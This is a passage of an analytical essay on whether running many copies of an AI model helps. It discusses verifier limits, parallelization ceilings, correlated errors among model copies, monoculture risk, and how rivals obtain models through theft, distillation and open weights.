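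Newer agents have the same difficulty. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on searching, programming, reasoning and using tools. Making four attempts instead of one raised coverage by about half. But the agents often missed the correct attempt when choosing among their own, and they sometimes did worse when they had more to choose from. GPT-5, used as an outside judge, generally chose less well than the agents themselves. Using more computing to choose doesn't necessarily help either. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), an open-weight model chose among programs it had written, and its accuracy levelled off well before it reached the computing limit.

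Iyengar gives an exact formula for what an unreliable checker costs. Suppose that the checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f. It then accepts an attempt with probability

s = p + f(1 − p)

If the user picks at random from the accepted answers, the chance of ending up with a correct one after N attempts is

(p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)<sup>N</sup>)

As N grows, the chance of ending up with a correct answer approaches p/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct. For the weak model in the earlier cost-per-success example, with a checker that accepts one in 20 wrong answers, this limit is 51%. The strong model succeeds 80% of the time with a single attempt, so it is more reliable than the weak model with unlimited attempts.

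When correct answers are rare, finding one requires an extremely good checker. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of being correct, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly include a correct answer. But if the checker accepts one wrong answer in 20, the user has at most about a 2% chance of picking a correct one. Raising that limit to 90% would require a checker that accepts only about one wrong answer in 9,000.

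Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found such limits in practice. They had models write short programs, accepted those that passed a standard set of tests, and then checked the accepted programs with a much more thorough set. The weaker the model, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. When the researchers penalized each accepted program that was wrong, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it was zero for weak models when the penalty was high enough. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) finds a related problem in mathematics, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong the more attempts the model needed before the checker accepted one.

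### One great singer or ten mediocre ones

For some work, many worse results can't replace one good one, even with perfect checking. Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) uses this idea to explain why slightly more talented performers can earn vastly more. Hearing ten mediocre singers in a row doesn't add up to hearing one outstanding performance. Recordings and broadcasts also let the best singer reach a huge audience with little extra effort. Together, these conditions let a few people take most of the market.

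The owner of the best AI model is in a similar position, except that every use of the model requires chips. A company that wants the strongest possible argument for a court case gains little from ten weaker ones. For such customers, the third premise holds for instances of the best model but not for instances of a rival's inferior model.

Quality also matters more when a job has many steps and one mistake ruins it. Michael Kremer built a theory of wages and development on such jobs in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. If each of n steps succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the job succeeds with probability q<sup>n</sup>.

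| Success rate per step | Job with 10 steps | Job with 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If a job has 100 steps and an error at any step ruins it, a model that gets 99.9% of steps right finishes about two and a half times as many jobs as one that gets 99% right. Kremer assumed that an employer can't replace one skilled worker with several less skilled ones at the same step. In his model, a firm that already has good workers at most steps gains the most from adding another, so highly skilled people end up working together.

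Copies of a model can get around Kremer's assumption if something reliably checks each step. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time. If each step is checked and the model can try it up to three times, it completes a given step 99.9% of the time and the whole job 90% of the time, using an average of 111 attempts at individual steps. If the check comes only at the end, the model must run the whole job about 38,000 times, on average, to succeed once. Whether many instances can nearly match a much better model therefore depends on where the checks are.

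### Can a million researchers work at once?

Forecasters who imagine millions of AI copies most often imagine them doing research. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that these forecasters have overlooked a limit on how many researchers can work usefully at the same time. He starts from non-rivalry, the same property that makes models cheap to copy. Because any number of people can use an algorithm once it is discovered, a second research team that discovers the same one adds almost nothing, whereas a second identical factory doubles output.

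Some steps also have to follow one another. Trammell imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many join the team, they won't finish in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how much this matters. If a share s of the work must happen in sequence and N researchers can divide up the rest perfectly, they finish faster than one researcher by a factor of

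1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

If 10% of the work must be done in sequence, ten researchers are 5.3 times as fast as one and 100 are 9.2 times as fast, but even 10,000 are not quite ten times as fast. Faster chips can reduce the time the sequential work takes, but adding more chips of the same speed can't.

The researchers also have to choose different lines of work, learn from one another's results and combine their findings. Trammell calls what lets them do this "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents as an example. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology.

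Trammell's model is stricter than ordinary diminishing returns because it has a ceiling on the speed of research at any given moment. If the available tools can coordinate 10,000 researchers, a million will get no more done until the tools improve. With ordinary diminishing returns, more researchers still speed up research. For example, if the speed of research rises with the square root of the number of researchers, a hundred times as many researchers always make research ten times as fast, and enough of them could achieve any speed.

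According to a well-known prediction, AI that does its own research would keep accelerating progress, because better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. The ceiling could alter this prediction, and Trammell distinguishes three cases.

| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens after AI automates research |
|---|---|
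| At least as fast as the effective number of researchers grows | Progress accelerates as the usual models predict |
| More slowly than that, but faster than the technological frontier advances | Progress still accelerates, but less quickly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | The growth rate may rise, but it doesn't keep rising |

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the usual case for acceleration. It estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, which is probably faster than research effort has grown, and concludes that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns even with a fixed number of chips. Those chips can run only a limited number of experiments, and a training run takes months, but the paper argues that better algorithms make both more efficient, so the delays should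 shrink as progress continues. This partly answers the objection about sequential steps, but not the one about coordination. Trammell accepts growth estimates like Forethought's as evidence, but argues that they can't settle the question without an estimate of how fast parallelization technology improves.

Trammell also gives reasons why AIs doing research may be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New instances can start with the same weights and background material, and they can share code and experimental records without years of education. This could raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. Each AI could also become more capable, which would speed up research without enlarging the team. But copies of one model currently think more alike than people do, so they are more likely to duplicate ideas.

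Hardly anyone has studied how many agents can work on a problem before adding more helps little. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and seeing when the extra agents mostly repeat work or get in one another's way.

### Experiments with teams of agents

Existing experiments use much smaller teams. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It tested four team designs. In the simplest, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers. In the second, a lead agent divided the task and checked the results. In the third, the agents debated until they agreed. The fourth combined a lead agent with direct messages between the others. The experiment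 covered 260 combinations of model, design and task.

| Task | One agent's success rate | Best team design's success rate | Change with best design | Change with worst design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
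| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

Averaged over all the tasks and designs, the teams did 0.3% worse than one agent. Financial analysis divided well because one agent could read the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. The Minecraft tasks were harder to divide. A single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, but only the third was necessary. Teams also tended to lose their advantage on tasks where one agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

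These results count only partly against the third premise. Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total number of steps as a single agent, so the experiment tests whether dividing a fixed amount of computing among several agents improves results. The copying argument is about owners who can add more computing. The software and command-line tests also used only 20 problems for each combination, so the small differences in those rows mean little.

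*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents running the same model. On reasoning tasks such as formal logic, accuracy rose to a peak and then dropped sharply as the team grew. Accuracy held up better on knowledge questions. Teams of small models only got worse as they grew. The larger models in these tests date from 2024, and newer ones may work together better. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) studies agents that deal with customers and concludes that anyone proposing a team should have to show that it beats a single agent.

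### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes equations

In September 2026, OpenAI used a group of 10,000 agents to solve one of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. The problem asks whether a smooth fluid flow described by the Navier–Stokes equations can ever break down. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents took about 88 hours to find that it can. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours turning the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify.

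In OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on this problem. That is 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. Together, the agents produced about 410,000 tokens a second. A single agent writing at the average agent's speed would have needed a century to produce as much.

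The computing required was modest by industry standards. A single GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 with short prompts produces about as many tokens a second as OpenAI's effort did, though matching that rate with very long prompts would take about 40 racks. OpenAI's model may well need more computing per token. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which makes the share for Navier–Stokes about $6.5 million.

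Mathematics suits a large team of agents because a checker like Lean rejects wrong proofs, so one success among thousands of failures is enough. But nobody has reported what 1,000 agents would have achieved in the same time, or 10,000 agents running an older model. OpenAI says it started the project partly because its new internal model was so much better than earlier ones. It tried that model on all the open Millennium problems, and the September announcement reported a solution to one.

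The agents may also have had a good starting point. Scientific American traces the approach, called forcing, to the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who looked for a breakdown by using a term in the equations that most experts ignored. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge pursued it with help from Anthropic's models, and after about a year, on August 15, they used it to solve a simpler, frictionless version of the problem. OpenAI began on September 1, after its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Its proof also relies on an outside force. Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of his and Alpöge's work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If a hint did reach the agents, it could have raised each attempt's chance of success far more than doubling the number of agents would have.

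## Identical copies and shared errors

All instances of a model have the same weights, so they share whatever gaps and misconceptions training left in them. If a developer puts the same question to 1,000 instances, their answers differ mostly because the program picks each token partly at random. Agreement among 900 of them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among 900 of 1,000 independent respondents. A formula from survey research gives a rough estimate of how many independent opinions the 1,000 instances are worth.

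Suppose that n judges each answer correctly with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of judges who are right, which measures how much that share fluctuates by chance:

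variance = (p(1 − p) / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For independent judges the last factor is 1, and the variance shrinks towards zero as n grows. Asking how many independent judges would have the same variance gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Copies | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 34 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 50 | 10 | 2 |

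The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, any number of copies is worth at most two independent judges.

The effective number measures how steady a vote is, not how often the majority is right. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that voting still converges on the truth if shared influences never push the members' chance of being right below one half. On questions where they do, extra votes don't help. Suppose a model answers ordinary questions correctly 90% of the time, but one question in ten is misleading, and it answers those correctly only 20% of the time. A single copy is right 83% of the time overall. A thousand copies voting get almost every ordinary question right and almost every misleading one wrong, so their accuracy levels off at 90%. The majority of a thousand independent judges, each 83% accurate, would almost never be wrong.

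### Jobs that shared errors harm

Shared errors weaken voting most directly, but they also weaken checking. A copy that reviews another copy's work is likely to accept mistakes it would have made itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had leading models mark other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The markers overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. The overstatement was often largest for models from the marker's own company.

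Forecasting has the same weakness. Douven (2026) explains in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that averaging many forecasts works because partly independent errors cancel, so averaging doesn't remove errors that all point the same way.

When copies do separate routine tasks, by contrast, correlation between their errors doesn't change the average number of mistakes. If 1,000 copies each translate one letter a day, with a 1% chance of a serious mistake, the owner can expect ten bad letters a day on average. The third premise of the copying argument therefore holds for this kind of work. Correlation only changes how the mistakes are spread across days. If errors are independent, the daily number of bad letters will usually be between 4 and 16, but if they are correlated, it may be zero on most days and several hundred on a day when every letter contains a phrase that the model misreads.

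Searching for an answer falls somewhere in between, since one correct answer is enough if something can recognize it. In *AgentFugue* (2026), adding copies of the same agent, up to eight, kept improving results on difficult web searches.

### How often models make the same mistake

Copies of one model often repeat the same mistakes. *Social Chain of Thought* (2026) had instances of Qwen-2.5-32B, a mid-sized open-weight model, diagnose medical cases, and found a correlation of 0.69 between their errors. By the formula, no number of such copies is worth more than 1.4 independent diagnosticians. *MortarBench* (2026) gave models two versions of the same mortgage task with different documents. A model that failed the first version was 3 to 10.7 times as likely to fail the second as one that passed the first.

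The mistakes are often identical in detail. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models had to follow a path through an image and report a sequence of eight colours. Such a sequence can be wrong in a great many ways, but when two runs of the same model both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model.

Models from different developers also share errors. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas guessing among the three wrong options would produce agreement a third of the time. On a second set of questions, covering 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% for guessing. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this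 Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with accuracy among 130 models. Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, because two models that correctly answer a wrongly marked question are counted as sharing an error.

Shared errors make panels of models less accurate than their size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli calculates that nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the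 time.

Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the same kind of question. People are also far from independent, though roughly twice as independent as the models. The comparison favors people somewhat because the answer key came from human votes. But on a different task with fixed answers, the nine models were again equivalent to two independent judges.

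A panel of models can do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and they often outvoted the ones that were right.

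The highest published figure for forecasting overstates how much models share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who always forecast close to 50% would therefore have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if the small differences between their forecasts were random.

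### Sameness in open-ended answers

Many jobs have no single right answer, and a thousand copies doing such a job may all have the same few ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. They scored the similarity of each pair of responses with a program that turns text into numbers. Responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. For the same request, responses from one model averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and responses from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same developer wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

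Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated requests are a poor standard of comparison, since any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and vocabulary. They found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them score above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The answers are therefore still unusually similar, but less so than the original study suggested.

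It is also unclear whether people would give more varied answers than the models, because neither study measured how much human answers to the same requests vary. Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors for time from 15 newer models, and about 80% mentioned a river, but the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time.

### One fault in every copy

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting intruders on customers' computers. The program supplied 20 values, the update made it look for a 21st, and Windows computers that loaded the update crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had crashed 8.5 million computers by then. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The affected organizations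 had little else in common, but their computers failed together because they ran the same program.

A widely used AI model carries the same kind of risk, and an opponent can exploit it deliberately. Human sentries may not all fall for the same trick, but an input that misleads one copy of a model will probably mislead the others. If the developer sells access to the model, the opponent can search for such an input in private and save it for when it matters.

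Standardized equipment has always had this drawback. The Soviets needed only one captured Tiger to study the weaknesses of all of them. Armies standardize anyway, because any trained crew can then use any tank and mechanics can repair one with parts from another.

Identical copies of software fail together because they share the same faults, but this also lets their owner correct a fault in every copy at once. The German army had to modify its Tiger tanks one at a time to correct a weakness. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide to building language software, recommends working first on errors with a common cause, because one correction removes many failures.

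The CrowdStrike case shows a limit to this. A computer that crashes on startup can't download a correction, so technicians had to restart many of the machines by hand and delete the bad file. But an AI developer that runs its model in its own data centres can reload the previous weights as quickly as it loaded the new ones. It can also give a new version to a few instances first, much as CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages.

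Restoring the old weights doesn't help if the old model has the same fault. The developer then has to retrain the model or add a filter, both of which are harder than deleting a file. The developer also has to know the fault exists. Falcon's failure was obvious within minutes, but when a thousand copies agree on a wrong answer, there is no sign that anything is wrong.

Economists and philosophers call it algorithmic monoculture when many organizations use the same algorithm to make a type of decision. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organization that adopts it and still leave society worse off. Kim and colleagues simulated the effect in hiring, with 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms all used one model, 75% of applicants would get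 no interview. With models chosen at random, about 20% got none. If the firms ranked applicants independently and at random, the figure would be 0.3%. Some agreement is desirable, though, because good employers should tend to prefer the same well-qualified people.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that most of the usual objections to monoculture fail. It accepts that several different algorithms gather more information than one, if that one is no better than any of the others. A leader's model is assumed to be better, so its owner may still do best by using it everywhere.

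### How much variety the remedies recover

The easiest remedy is to give the copies different instructions, but it helps little. In *Social Chain of Thought*, assigning the diagnosticians different personas lowered the correlation from 0.69 to 0.65, which raises the ceiling from 1.4 independent judges to 1.5. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, had eight instances of an open-weight model vote on 50 olympiad-level problems. They solved 39.3 on average with identical prompts, and 38, 40 and 40 with three different mixtures of strategies. A smaller model solved 31, so replacing the model mattered far more than rewording its instructions.

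Discussion among copies doesn't add much either. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.5, instructed to act as a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert, debate whether a text supported a claim. The best rewrite of their instructions raised accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points, but the panel got 49 of 120 test cases wrong under every set of instructions Ji tried. The agents had the same weights and evidence, so they could add little to each other's answers. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that discussion improves forecasts in groups of different models but not in groups of copies.

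For creative work, different wording helps somewhat more. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for unusual metaphors, the most common idea's share fell from 48% of classifiable answers to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

Mixing models works better than relying on copies of one. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) took 12 answers to each problem from one strong model and tried several ways of choosing among them. Choosing by agreement with other models beat taking the strong model's own most common answer on all seven tests, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points.

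Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a narrower task, can also produce a model worth combining with others. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 questions. The best combination used two forecasts from a fine-tuned open-weight model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was the third-best forecaster on its own, but the hardest to replace because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. With so few questions, the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gains.

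But variety can reduce accuracy. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had panels of models choose the better of two responses to each of 400 requests.

| Panel | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models, including those three | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
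| The six frontier models and the five small ones | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Adding the small models to the six frontier models doubled the effective number and raised accuracy slightly. But the panel of three was still the most accurate, even though its errors were the most correlated. On a second set of requests, where the frontier models had a smaller advantage, the mixed panel did best.

The remedies are awkward for a developer with a clear lead, because no other model is as good as its own. To get a second opinion of equal quality on a hard question of judgment, it has to pay to train a different model, so each independent model has a price, as each tank does. The developer in the earlier example, with $10 billion, could buy 9 billion units of work after training one model for $1 billion. If it trained five, it could buy only 5 billion. And if their errors were as correlated as those of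 the three frontier models from different companies, the five would be worth about 1.5 independent judges.

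## Rivals who copy the model too

The fourth premise of the copying argument is that a rival can't get the leader's model. This is in tension with the first premise, because anyone else with access to the file can copy it as quickly as its owner can, in under a minute. Romer calls an owner's ability to keep others out "excludability". A rival can steal the weights, train its own model on the leader's outputs, download a published model, or work out the leader's methods for itself.

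### Stolen weights

A rival that steals a model gets the whole model at full quality and can use it as soon as it has loaded the file onto suitable chips. The owner keeps its own copy, as General Electric kept its drawings, and may not notice the theft.

A rival that steals a model doesn't get the people, data and experiments behind it, and may not get the software that runs it efficiently. Once the leader trains a better model, the rival has to steal that one too or improve the old one on its own.

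RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 kinds of attack and sets out five levels of security, from one that would stop amateurs to one that could probably stop most attacks by the most capable states. It recommends keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them. That is hard to do while running a model in every data centre with room for it, because the weights have to be guarded at each one.

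Thieves can also take other secrets that help a rival build its own systems. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions a former Google engineer whom the US Justice Department indicted in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Yusuf Mahmood warned in written testimony to a US House committee that efforts to steal American AI tend to escalate and could eventually have substantial backing from China's security services.

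### Training on the leader's answers

Rivals can distill a stronger model without its file by training on its answers to a large number of questions. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a developer short of computing power can pay for an expensive answer once and use it many times.

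The answers cost little compared with training a leading model. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, takes about 4 billion tokens of text, and thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. At the $30 per million output tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-5.5, those quantities would cost $120,000 and $3 million.

How much skill a student model learns from the original depends on the student's size. The table shows the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and of four smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs.

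| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Easier mathematics (MATH) | Advanced science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of its teacher's ability on the easier mathematics but loses almost two-thirds of it on the competition problems. Epoch AI adds that distilled models may do better on popular tests than in general use, and that a developer still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get reasoning that works in many settings. Martens (2025), in *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe*, cites research in which student models learned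 less when the teacher was too far ahead of them, and compares this to having a university professor teach a primary school class.

Distillation can be fast if the rival already has a decent model to start from. Martens mentions a team that needed only 1,000 worked examples and seven hours of training. But the rival also needs access to the leader's model, so a developer can prevent distillation by keeping its best model for internal use, though it then gives up the revenue from selling access.

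A developer that sells access has trouble telling a distiller from a customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach. Lawfare describes a market of unofficial resellers who may charge 70% to 90% less than the official price and whose customers include students, professors and hobbyists as well as companies that distill.

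### How much distillation explains

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the six are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that Moonshot took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT for its Kimi models from mid-2025, and that Z.ai took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. They call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. They are more cautious about the state's role, saying the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

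The agencies also suggest that developers secretly make subtle changes to the answers they give suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the accusations as an attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. AsiaOne reports that at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models. The dispute is about using it on a competitor's model in breach of its terms.

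An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Training figures are consistent with both views. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and it scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities against GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train it and that OpenAI used about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> to train GPT-5, roughly 11 times as much, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. If distillation made Moonshot's compute four times as effective, in line with Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold gain, other improvements had to account for the remaining factor of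 nearly three. Distillation could then be the largest single cause and still explain only part of the result.

### Weights that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, rivals get a perfect and usually lawful copy within minutes. They don't get the leader's best model unless the leader publishes it, so the important gap is between that model and the best published one.

This borrowing goes both ways. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that other developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026.

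Companies that publish weights expect something in return. Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate in *Competing for the Future of AI* that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost to the developer. They attribute the rest of the return to what the developer learns from other people's adaptations, which improves its next model and attracts more users.

Epoch AI finds that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. On its index, the gap was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the lag in one dangerous field, cyberattacks, by matching each open model with the earliest closed model that does as well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the lag had shortened since 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight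 models* gives a later estimate for the same field.

| Comparison | Field | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open behind closed, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Open behind closed, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Open behind closed, most of 2025 | Cyberattacks (AISI) | 6 to 10 months |
| Open behind closed, mid-2026 | Cyberattacks (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Open behind closed, October 2026 | Cyberattacks (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
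| Chinese behind American, 2023 to 2025 | General | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |

Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models lag by seven months is probably out of date. Open models lag by four months on the same index, and China produced most of the leading open-weight models of 2026, so the Chinese lag can hardly have been much longer. In August the blogger scaling01 wrote in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had made the American lead less clear. Anthropic then set a new record on Epoch AI's index in November with Claude Fable 5.2.

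A four-month lag measures how long rivals took to reach a level they have already matched, so it doesn't mean they will match today's best model in four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) calculated that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, with a score of 51 on another general index, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. The lag also starts when a closed model goes on sale, and its developer may have been using it for months by then.

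### Working it out again

A rival can still follow the leader if all it learns from them is that something is possible. OpenAI began its work on the Navier–Stokes equations after a rumour that others had solved two Millennium problems. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, several developers had their own reasoning models, some trained with several times less compute.

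This route costs the most because the rival has to pay for its own experiments and training run. Epoch AI points out that if the run takes three months, the leader has three more months to move ahead. In return, the rival gets a model that it understands and can improve, and that doesn't depend on continued access to the leader's. The model's errors may also resemble the leader's somewhat less than a copy's would.

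Training a model to a given level of performance gets steadily cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) cites an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As costs fall, according to the paper, more developers can afford any given level of performance, and every developer can reach a higher level with the same budget. The developers that spend most therefore tend to stay ahead while their old capabilities spread to everyone else.

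Leaders lose this advantage where performance has a ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further spending on that problem has improved accuracy little since. Contests such as financial trading are at the other extreme, because a firm with a slightly better model can take most of the profit.

### A copy without the chips

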